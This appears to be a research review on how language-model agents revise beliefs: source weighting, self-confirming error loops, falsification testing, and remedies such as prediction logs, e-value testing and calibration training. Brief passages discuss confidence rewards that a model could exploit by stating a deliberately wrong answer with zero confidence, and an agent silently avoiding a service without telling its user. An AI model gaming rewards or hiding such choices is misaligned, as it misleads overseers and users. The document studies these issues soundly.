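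Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't reliably make it harder to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to give a confidence score with each answer were easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Models were also more likely to give in when their initial confidence was low.

### Does it matter who says it?

Models may give too much weight to where a statement comes from and too little to how much evidence it provides. This could explain why a model would favour its own conclusion over a measurement, but a person's objection over its own conclusion. The largest test of this idea supports the general principle, but not the ranking of people first, the model's own conclusions second and measurements last.

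Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15, whose answer is 127, along with a wrong value such as 137. All nine models in the arithmetic test accepted wrong values more often from a tool than from a user. The same value was more persuasive when a user wrote "my calculator showed" than when a user wrote "I believe the answer is". *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models relied more on documents than on users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset.

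Kawada and Kellis also measured how much of its original opinion a model kept. They compared the odds *O* between two answers before and after the model saw the evidence:

$$\ln O_{\text{after}} = k \ln O_{\text{before}} + \text{effect of the evidence}$$

A Bayesian would give its earlier answer a weight, *k*, of 1. All nine models gave it less, between 0.20 and 0.65, and each gave it less when the new evidence came from a tool than from a user. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and a rival 0.10, and a tool's report favours the rival four to one. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 0.69. With *k* at 0.4, it falls to 0.38, and the model switches to the rival when it should have kept its own answer.

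The models even accepted answers they could tell were wrong. On logic puzzles where checking a proposed solution is easy, each of the twelve models tested accepted at least 93% of the invalid solutions it had rejected when asked only to check them. The two tasks were in separate conversations, so the models couldn't see their earlier verdicts. In similar tests, most models did very little reasoning before answering. Gemma 4 31B, which sometimes did more, accepted wrong answers 45% of the time when it reasoned least and 21% when it reasoned most.

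So agents don't ignore data merely because it comes from a tool. A more likely reason is that they usually have to work out what raw results mean, whereas Kawada and Kellis's tools supplied a finished answer. The models in that study also hadn't committed to an answer in the conversation.

The coin-toss experiments give some support to the idea that raw results affect a model's estimate less than a summary of them does. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose by 0.10, the estimates of the three smallest models rose by only 0.002 to 0.03. When the prompt stated the counts instead, the estimates usually rose by 0.05 to 0.10. After one of these models wrote out a count of the heads, its estimate followed the share of heads almost perfectly. Qwen3.8-27B did nearly as well without writing out a count, so this weakness may be disappearing in newer models.

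It is therefore plausible that a model gives extra weight to its own conclusion when that conclusion is visible, even more weight to a direct contradiction, and little weight to a raw result until someone explains what it means. None of these studies tests all three effects together. Researchers would have to let an agent reach its own conclusion, then present the same contrary fact as a raw reading, as a tool's verdict and as a user's objection.

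## How can a belief keep the evidence against it from appearing?

In most of the studies so far, the contrary evidence was already in front of the agent, in a log, a dataset or a user's objection. But an agent also chooses what to observe, and its beliefs influence that choice. Liao and colleagues describe the loop that results:

1. The agent reads a conclusion from its memory, such as "API X failed".
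2. It chooses an action with that conclusion in mind.
3. The action determines what the agent can observe next.
4. The agent writes its reading of the observation back into memory.

If the stored conclusion is false, the loop can produce the "self-reinforcing error" that BeliefMem was designed to prevent, because the agent keeps collecting observations that fit the conclusion. In the API example, the belief lasts but doesn't grow stronger, because an agent that stops calling the service gets no evidence either way. To become more certain, the agent also has to misread something or treat something as evidence that isn't.

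### Getting stuck without any bias

Suppose a healthy service times out on 40% of calls and a dead one on 95%. An agent starts out 80% confident that the service is healthy, updates by Bayes' theorem, and permanently stops calling the service if its confidence falls below 30%. Each timeout multiplies the odds that the service is healthy by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

| Timeouts in a row | Confidence that the service is healthy | Chance that a healthy service does this |
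|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 6.4% |

The agent gives up after three timeouts, so it abandons at least 6.4% of healthy services. It also abandons some that answer once or twice and then time out many times in a row, which brings the total to about 7.3%.

The agent has reasoned correctly. Its confidence is calibrated, because 23% of the services it abandons after three timeouts are healthy. Its updates also satisfy the martingale property, so neither a calibration test nor the Martingale Score would detect a problem.

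The problem is the stopping rule. A threshold of 0.30 makes sense if the agent has only one more use for the service and a call is worth making whenever it has at least a 21.5% chance of success (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05). After three timeouts the chance is only 17.6%. But a success would raise the agent's confidence to 0.78, which is useful to know if it will need the service again. If a success adds one point and every call subtracts 0.215, a fourth call by itself loses 0.039 points on average, but the chance to follow a success with a fifth call adds 0.047. The fourth call is therefore worth making even if the agent will need the service only once more after it.

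Looking ahead makes an agent more patient, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the truth. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options of unknown value, such as slot machines. Rothschild's shop can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how many customers would buy at each. If it values present profit more than future profit, its best strategy is to experiment for a while and then settle on one price forever, and it may settle on the worse one. Economists call this incomplete learning. It happens because every experiment costs the shop some profit, while the value of the information keeps shrinking.

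*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a similar trap in games. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and everything they observe fits those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects a price war, and so never learn that there wouldn't have been one. Similarly, an agent that is sure API X never works won't call it, so its log will contain nothing that contradicts the belief.

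The damage grows if the world changes while the agent assumes it hasn't. Suppose that 5% of dead services come back each day and that healthy ones stay healthy. After 30 days, about 83% of the services the agent abandoned after three timeouts would be working, but its confidence in each would still be 0.23. If the agent allowed for repairs, its confidence would be back above 0.30 after two days and it would try again.

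### Contrary signals that count as support

Rabin and Schrag modelled the misreading of evidence in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). A person starts with two equally likely hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with probability θ. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary signal as supporting it with probability *q*. They don't know that they do this, and otherwise follow Bayes' theorem. A person who leans towards the false hypothesis therefore sees apparent support for it with probability:

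$$(1-\theta) + q\,\theta$$

If each signal is right with probability θ, and people misread evidence against their current belief as support for it with probability *q*, someone who leans the wrong way will tend to see more support than opposition when *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ). That person may grow ever more certain of a falsehood however many signals arrive. When signals are right 70% of the time, the threshold is about 0.29, and a *q* of 0.4 leaves about 13% of people increasingly certain of the falsehood, compared with none if they read every signal correctly.

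It's less clear whether agents misread evidence in this way. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on memory for long tasks, describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot through later updates, although the observations repeatedly showed that the pot was empty. It later got its location wrong again. The error about the pot persisted, but it didn't form a closed loop, because the contrary evidence arrived every time. The example also doesn't show that the agent took the empty pot as support for its claim.

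*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists among its failures the "false assumption", which is closer to Rabin and Schrag's model. An agent commits early to a premise it has not verified, then treats intermediate results as confirmation when they should make it recheck the premise.

An agent can also grow more certain with no new signal by treating its own notes as evidence. Suppose the agent that abandoned a service at 0.23 writes a note that API X seems to be dead. At the start of each later session, it reads the note, treats it as an independent report that is twice as likely if the service is dead as if it works, and saves the new conclusion. It never calls the service. The last column of the table shows what its confidence would be after one successful call.

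| Times the agent has reread its note | Confidence that the service is healthy | Confidence after one successful call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

After four sessions, even a successful call would leave the agent below its threshold of 0.30, so it would keep avoiding a service that had just worked. This belief does reinforce itself. The error is double counting, but it's harder to notice across sessions because the agent no longer sees the three timeouts and the note looks like a separate finding.

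### Which tests do agents choose?

An agent can also test a belief many times without running a test that could disprove it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this with people in 1960. He told them that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fit. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the rule was "increasing numbers".

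In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with eleven language models (a model with its reasoning mode on and off counts as two). On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule and then proposed a triple. All eleven proposed more triples that fit their current guess than triples that didn't, and the ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those with higher ratios tended to find more.

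The choice of tests probably caused some of that difference. When two prompts encouraged the reasoning models to look for contrary examples, their average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. But the choice of tests can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules with reasoning on and 33% with it off, even though it tried to disprove its guesses much less often with reasoning on.

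Proposing examples that fit a guess works well when the guess is too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule, so it refutes the guess. Such tests are useless only when the guess is too narrow, because then everything that fits the guess also fits the rule.

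*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests models on 100 games in which the hidden rule can be broader than the model's guess. For example, a model that sees three vertebrates may guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". Every vertebrate it then proposes will fit the rule, so testing only vertebrates can't show that the guess is too narrow. Most models without extended reasoning mostly proposed examples that fit their current guess (66% to 82% of their tests), and the best of them found the rule in 41% of games. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, proposed such examples only 27% of the time and found the rule in 75% of games. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12%.

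A model that proposes only vertebrates gets no evidence against its theory from those proposals. In the game, if it announces the wrong rule, it is told so and has to continue. An agent that forms a theory about a dataset or an unreliable tool usually has no one to tell it that the theory is wrong.

Success can also hide a mistake when two explanations predict the same result. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, stepping on a white plus turns a key, and a goal opens once the key matches a pattern. The model stepped on the plus, noticed a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened, as both the real rule and the model's mistaken one predicted. Several turns later the model corrected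 its mistake, realising that "the plus was NEVER collected".

Stepping on the plus a second time would have distinguished between the explanations earlier. Human players turned the key again before entering the goal in 9 of 18 recordings, and the model did so in one of four full-length plays. Aioanei and colleagues do not infer a motive from this, since a player may return to the plus for other reasons.

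Checking more often takes time, though. After the model was trained to check its rules, it did so far more often but completed fewer levels within the same time limits. An agent that tests every belief may run out of time to use any of them, which is the same trade-off that Rothschild's shop faces.

The hypotheses an agent considers also limit the tests it runs. If it never considers that two things might be unrelated, it has little reason to design an experiment that would show this clearly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles behind recent papers and asked for hypotheses. The human researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction of no effect or no difference, in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so less often. For 90.6% of the papers where the researchers had proposed one, none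 of the models did.

The study also surveyed 6,749 scientists about the quality of the ideas, but a text classifier counted the null hypotheses. The result is only weak evidence about how agents investigate, because null hypotheses were rare among people too and each model could propose only as many hypotheses as the authors had. The models also had no data to explore, so the study shows the hypotheses they propose first but not what they would test after a surprising result.

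### Keeping only the evidence that raises confidence

An agent that looks for evidence fairly can still make its belief self-confirming through its rule for storing that evidence. If it keeps a result only when the result raises its confidence, it will, on average, end up more confident than it started.

Tsao, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Mapping Smarter, Not Harder*, built an agent with a rule of this kind. The agent had to match the fields in one company's security logs to those in another's without an answer key. For instance, it had to decide whether "LocalPort" is the source or the destination of a connection. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-4o attempted every match three times, and the agent used the agreement among the attempts as its confidence. Where the attempts disagreed, it searched the web and kept what it found only if its confidence rose.

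The method raised accuracy on 66 expert-checked matches from 72.7% to 93.9%, so much of the evidence the agent kept must have been good. Average confidence ended at 95.2%, 1.3 percentage points above accuracy, and a single match is worth about 1.5 points. Tsao and colleagues still call the overconfidence persistent. When they used ten attempts per round instead of three, confidence fell to 89.3%, below the accuracy of 92.1%. Some of the overconfidence therefore probably came from measuring agreement across only three attempts, not from the rule for keeping evidence.

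A more serious weakness is that the agent searched only where its attempts disagreed. If all three gave the same wrong answer, its confidence was at the maximum and it didn't look for evidence that could correct the mistake. The filter would also have accepted evidence that made all three attempts agree on a wrong answer, and the search would then have ended. The agent's average confidence can't reveal either problem. At the end, four of the 66 matches were wrong and the agent still had conflicting answers for four fields. If these were the same fields, the agent had at least flagged its mistakes for a person to review, but the paper doesn't report whether they were.

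### False beliefs in long-running agents

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a long run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The independent developer Joel Zhang built the scaffold, which kept a list of goals and replaced the detailed history with a summary every 100 turns. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The model confused the versions and spent "many, many hours" trying to find the tea or give it to him.

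Google calls the general problem "context poisoning". False statements get into the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but it sometimes contributed to these fixations.

The agent's belief that it needed the tea was partly self-confirming, because while it searched for tea, it wasn't buying the drink that would have shown the tea to be unnecessary. But its repeated failures to find any should have made it doubt that the tea existed. If its summaries had recorded all those failures accurately, that might have been enough to end the search.

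*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports a clearer case of persistent error, in agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt at a task and reread it before the next. Across 16 household tasks, the agents wrote 121 reflections, which mostly repeated one another and never named the right object. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine but wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave. It was given the correct instructions at the start of every attempt, so the evidence against its belief was not hidden.

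Erasing the agent's reflections let it solve two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt, while the same two took seven and eight attempts with the reflections. It failed the other 14 within ten attempts even with the reflections erased, so bad reflections weren't its only problem. These logs came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini always named the right object.

In this study's household tasks, agents learned only that they had failed, so they lacked evidence that could rule out most wrong diagnoses. Reflections got stuck in 32% of the household tasks that needed reflection, but in only 17% (4 of 23) of programming tasks, where test results identify the error. The programming sample is small and the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that vague feedback protects false beliefs.

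The best evidence of a closed loop comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and raised platforms. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. They had no task, only a general instruction to be curious. The researchers then gave them set goals and compared them with newcomers, whose notes were empty. The experienced agents usually did better, but two of them built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's.

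One agent that was weak at building had wrongly noted that the "place" action couldn't stack blocks reliably and that it should throw blocks instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers over five runs. The note had steered the agent away from the action that would have refuted it. The experiment establishes that the note was making the agent build worse, which the Pokémon case can't, but it doesn't show how often the agent had tried placing blocks after writing the note.

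Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one, either in its 30 hours or in the later tests. It had no false note to erase, but it chose to spend most of its time laying out patterns on the ground, which gave it little chance to discover how to make the jump.

A third agent recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but it corrected this belief when it later came across the note and tried again at a greater height. It then used the rock to climb to the highest point on the island. This agent had hours to spare and instructions to explore, whereas an agent with a job to finish has much less reason to retest an old conclusion.

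All of these long-running agents played games or did simulated chores. Closed loops in commercial agents may be harder to document, because a log records the calls an agent makes, not the ones it avoids. Users could supply some of the missing evidence, but only if they know what the agent believes. *Operative Contexts* uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for when outdated or uncertain information guides an agent's actions without the user seeing it. If an assistant avoids a service without saying so, its user may see only slightly worse results and never think to tell it that the service is working again.

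## What makes agents revise their theories more faithfully?

An agent that wrongly avoids a service needs something to make it check whether the service works. Researchers have tried rules in the scaffold, different training, better prompts and second opinions. They have mostly measured whether the agent's answers improved, and less often whether a particular belief changed by as much as the evidence required.

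### Writing down the prediction first

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (BCO; Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) required an agent to predict each result before seeing it. The agent's job was to improve a scaffold around a fixed model. In each round, it edited the scaffold's code, ran the new version on a set of tasks, and read the scores and logs. BCO has the agent keep its reasons for each edit in a document that carries over to the next round, whereas normally they are lost when the round ends.

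Each belief in the document has these fields:

- a claim that a result could refute
- the conditions under which the claim applies
- a confidence from 0 to 1
- a status: hypothesis, confirmed or refuted
- the evidence for it
- the evidence against it, in a separate list
- its "mass", which is roughly how many observed failures it explains

Some beliefs are about how the scaffold behaves, and others are about mistakes the grader tends to make. The document starts empty, and the instructions forbid filling it with guesses.

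A round has four steps:

1. The agent grades its last prediction against the raw results, ignoring any final message in which the tested agent describes its own success.
2. It revises the beliefs that those results bear on, and adds an entry to a permanent history.
3. It chooses an edit that either tests an uncertain belief or makes use of a well-supported one.
4. Before changing any code, it writes down which belief is at stake, which tasks should improve and by how much, and what result would refute the belief.

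In round 15 on the GAIA benchmark, the agent believed the model was losing track of evidence in long histories. It predicted that answering from a short summary would raise success on the affected tasks by at least 0.10. The change fixed five tasks but broke four others, because it also replaced correct answers. In round 16, the agent used the summary only when a run had ended without a usable answer. Five more tasks succeeded, none got worse, and the overall success rate rose from 0.450 to 0.575.

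The rules also helped the agent ignore a misleading result. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score changed after one edit, but the logs contained no sign that the new code had taken effect. The agent recorded the test as void and did not change its belief.

Chen and colleagues compared BCO with a control that had the same scores, logs and earlier versions, but no document or prediction step. They tested the resulting scaffolds on tasks that neither method had used when editing.

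| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Original scaffold | Control | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 400 | 0.148 | 0.533 | 0.608 |
| LoCoMo | 1,449 | 0.295 | 0.375 | 0.453 |
| GAIA | 99 | 0.283 | 0.343 | 0.495 |
| AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) | 372 | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.796 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | 0.477 | 0.470 | 0.492 |

BCO beat the control on all five reported benchmarks, by 0.022 to 0.152, but each gap comes from a single run of each method. The Terminal-Bench gap amounts to one or two tasks, and it comes from a second set of training tasks, which the researchers chose because the first set gave unstable results. With the first set, BCO scored 0.463 and the control 0.455, both slightly below the original scaffold's 0.470. The researchers left out a sixth benchmark because its results were too noisy, and the ranking on it changed from run to run.

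Another experiment tested whether the document's content mattered. A fresh model predicted which types of question each of 40 edits would help or harm. It received either no document, the real document without that edit's outcome, or a falsified copy with the same length, format and vocabulary.

| | No document | Falsified | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted improvements that happened | 44% | 46% | 54% |
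| Predicted setbacks that happened | 14% | 18% | 22% |

The real content helped, although most of the predicted setbacks still didn't happen. The 40 edits came from four runs. The real document did better in all four, but that is too few runs for a statistically significant result.

BCO mainly addresses unused results and self-confirming beliefs, because the agent has to say in advance what would count against its belief and then look for it. It does little about overconfidence. In the two runs with detailed records, the agent predicted a net improvement in all 60 rounds, partly because the instructions ask for an improvement every time. The agent also grades its own predictions. It's unclear how much the prediction step helps beyond keeping notes. In short runs on LongMemEval, BCO averaged 0.467 and an agent with free-form notes averaged 0.427, but results for the same method varied by more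 than that difference.

The finished scaffolds also depended on the model they were built for. Chen and colleagues replaced the original model with GPT-5.6-luna and left the scaffolds unchanged. BCO's scaffold was still the best on GAIA. On AppWorld, it copied all of its notes into the prompt on every turn. The original model wrote little, so the agent had no reason from the original runs to doubt that unlimited notes were safe. The new model wrote more and overflowed its context window. At the highest reasoning setting, 99 of the 372 tasks produced no output, and BCO scored 0.516 against the control's 0.685. BCO was marginally ahead on the tasks that every scaffold completed.

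### Counting every test

BCO leaves the agent to decide how much a result should change its confidence. POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses a formula instead. It starts with a claim, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. It then tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no such effect. One agent designs a test, and another runs it on existing data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

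An agent that can keep testing until it gets the result it wants will often get it by chance. With five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 23%. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such bets don't make money on average. If the agent bets its whole payout on the next test each time, the e-values multiply, and the final payout still averages at most one dollar. The chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would by itself bring the average above one dollar. The same limit applies if the agent decides after each test whether to continue, because no stopping rule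 can make these bets profitable on average. The agent can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the product reaches 20.

The conversion formula is:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

The ZAP70 example in the paper fits κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. The agent completed three tests, and a fourth failed to run:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
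| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity rise and fall with theirs across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter the gene's activity also alter the pathway's? | failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The product is above 20, so the agent can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The agent had to include the disappointing first test, which halved the total, and this requirement guards against keeping only favourable evidence. But the formula never gives an e-value below 0.5, so even the clearest failure only halves the total, while one strong success can multiply it by 20 or more.

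POPPER tries to refute the opposite of the agent's theory, whereas Karl Popper, the philosopher Huang and colleagues named it after, held that scientists should try to refute their own theories. A low product means only that the agent hasn't established its claim. POPPER limits how often an agent accepts a false theory, but it has no rule for when the agent should give up a theory it already holds.

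The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each separate test must be true too.
- The agent must choose each test without having seen the data for it. POPPER shows the designing agent only descriptions of the datasets.
- The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because an agent can easily propose a test that has little to do with its claim. A separate language model call therefore checks each test for relevance before the agent runs it.

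To measure false acceptances, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no claim was true. They aimed for a 10% error rate, which requires a product of only 10. On three sets of claims, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false ones, and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, the error rates on the two sets about genes rose to 34% and 30%. When a language model estimated the strength of the evidence directly, the error rates were 15%, 2% and 18%, which fits Murphy's finding that models are bad at estimating likelihoods.

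These results came from Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims in one of the gene sets. The mathematics protects an agent from accepting false claims only if its tests are relevant and it calculates the p-values correctly.

### Training for honest confidence

Correcting confidence figures afterwards doesn't change how the model arrives at them, but training can. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, however confident it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score, a method they call RLCR. If *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is:

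$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence *q* equal to *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 0.30, and −0.27 if it states 0.90.

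Some penalties can reward a model for giving an answer it knows is wrong. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving such an answer and stating zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw, even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that a model could exploit, but found no concrete evidence that models did so on practical datasets when correctness counted too.

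Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and it answered almost as many questions correctly (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 with no extra training, so it was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

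The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have helped. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this may happen because a model can learn only from confidence values it produces during training. If it almost never states 0.40, it has little chance to learn when 0.40 would be right. Qwen3-14B reached a calibration error of 0.031 when trained instead to state a confidence derived from its internal activity. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning.

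### Training to update

Calibration rewards address overconfidence in a finished answer, but they don't teach a model how much to revise its beliefs when it sees new evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach this directly. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The problem is small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

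According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues trained models in two ways. One group imitated an assistant that always knew the user's choice. The other imitated the exact Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. This table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%:

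| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on the correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian guesses were better training data than the correct answers. A likely reason is that in the early rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences the model can't know yet, whereas the Bayesian guess follows from what it has seen.

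In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these trained models more closely. Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on the correct choices. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either version. The researchers also estimated each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. When they transferred the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs into the version trained on correct choices, that version agreed with the Bayesian assistant more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained version did. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

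This training is the most direct remedy for faulty updating, including entrenchment. But both trained versions remained overconfident, giving too much probability to their preferred flight. Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to hotel bookings and online shopping. Like the flight task, these involve learning a user's preferences from their choices, whereas an agent with unreliable tools also has to judge whether its observations are true.

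The method also needs a good teacher, which is hard to find when nobody can calculate the Bayesian answer. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tried Llama-3.1-70B as a teacher in two tasks where the agent must choose informative questions. The model chose the most informative question 30% of the time when identifying a circuit and 0.2% of the time when learning someone's taste in films. An agent trained on this behaviour would learn to choose tests poorly, which is one source of self-confirming beliefs.

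### Prompts

Telling a model to think critically barely reduces entrenchment. He et al. found an average Martingale Score of 0.072 with a critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 without one, a difference well within the margin of error. Even a prompt that told models to defend their existing belief raised the score only to 0.082.

With the critical-thinking prompt, the average score in step-by-step forecasting improved from 0.031 to 0.018. Most of that improvement came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the score worsened for three of the other five models.

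Prompting also does little to reduce overconfidence. When Damani and colleagues had an ordinarily trained model analyse its own uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with their reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Specific instructions may work better than a general instruction to be critical, which leaves the model to decide what to doubt. In Jhaveri and colleagues' rule-guessing game, it helped to prompt models to run a particular kind of test, looking for contrary examples.

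### Should an agent obey its own criticism?

Many agents criticise their own conclusions and then keep them. One possible remedy is to make them drop any conclusion that their self-assessment rejects. Agolli (2026) calls this rule the veto and argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that it can make an agent worse, even if its self-assessments are usually right. Philosophers use "epistemic akrasia" to mean believing something while also believing that you aren't justified in believing it.

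In Agolli's main example, an agent correctly works out that attackers could exploit a flaw in a software library. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't find a mistake. The warning is higher-order evidence because it is about the agent's reasoning rather than the software. If the agent can't tell good warnings from bad ones, it should give up its conclusion, since most of the warnings are right.

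But an agent may be able to tell sound conclusions from unsound ones without being able to report how. A model's internal confidence can affect which answers it keeps, while its self-assessment may have no access to that signal. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received such a warning, of which 100 are sound. The internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping either scores zero. The self-assessment has no access to the internal signal but has a different clue.

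| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| The same, but with the veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The veto lowers the score by 13 points, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. A self-assessment can therefore be accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

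Negative self-assessments are still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it assessed negatively are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it assessed positively. Agolli therefore proposes that the agent should check a conclusion after a negative self-assessment, and should be forced to drop it only if there is evidence that this improves results in such disputed cases. If each check is reliable and deducts 0.2 points, checking these 101 conclusions before reporting them earns about 37 points, compared with 13 for reporting them unchecked.

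The argument is valid, but the example depends heavily on its numbers. The veto would break even if the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were 1.3 points instead of one, and a false report could easily warrant a larger penalty than that. The veto would also break even if the signal were present in 6.5% rather than 5% of the unsound conclusions that the self-assessment rejects.

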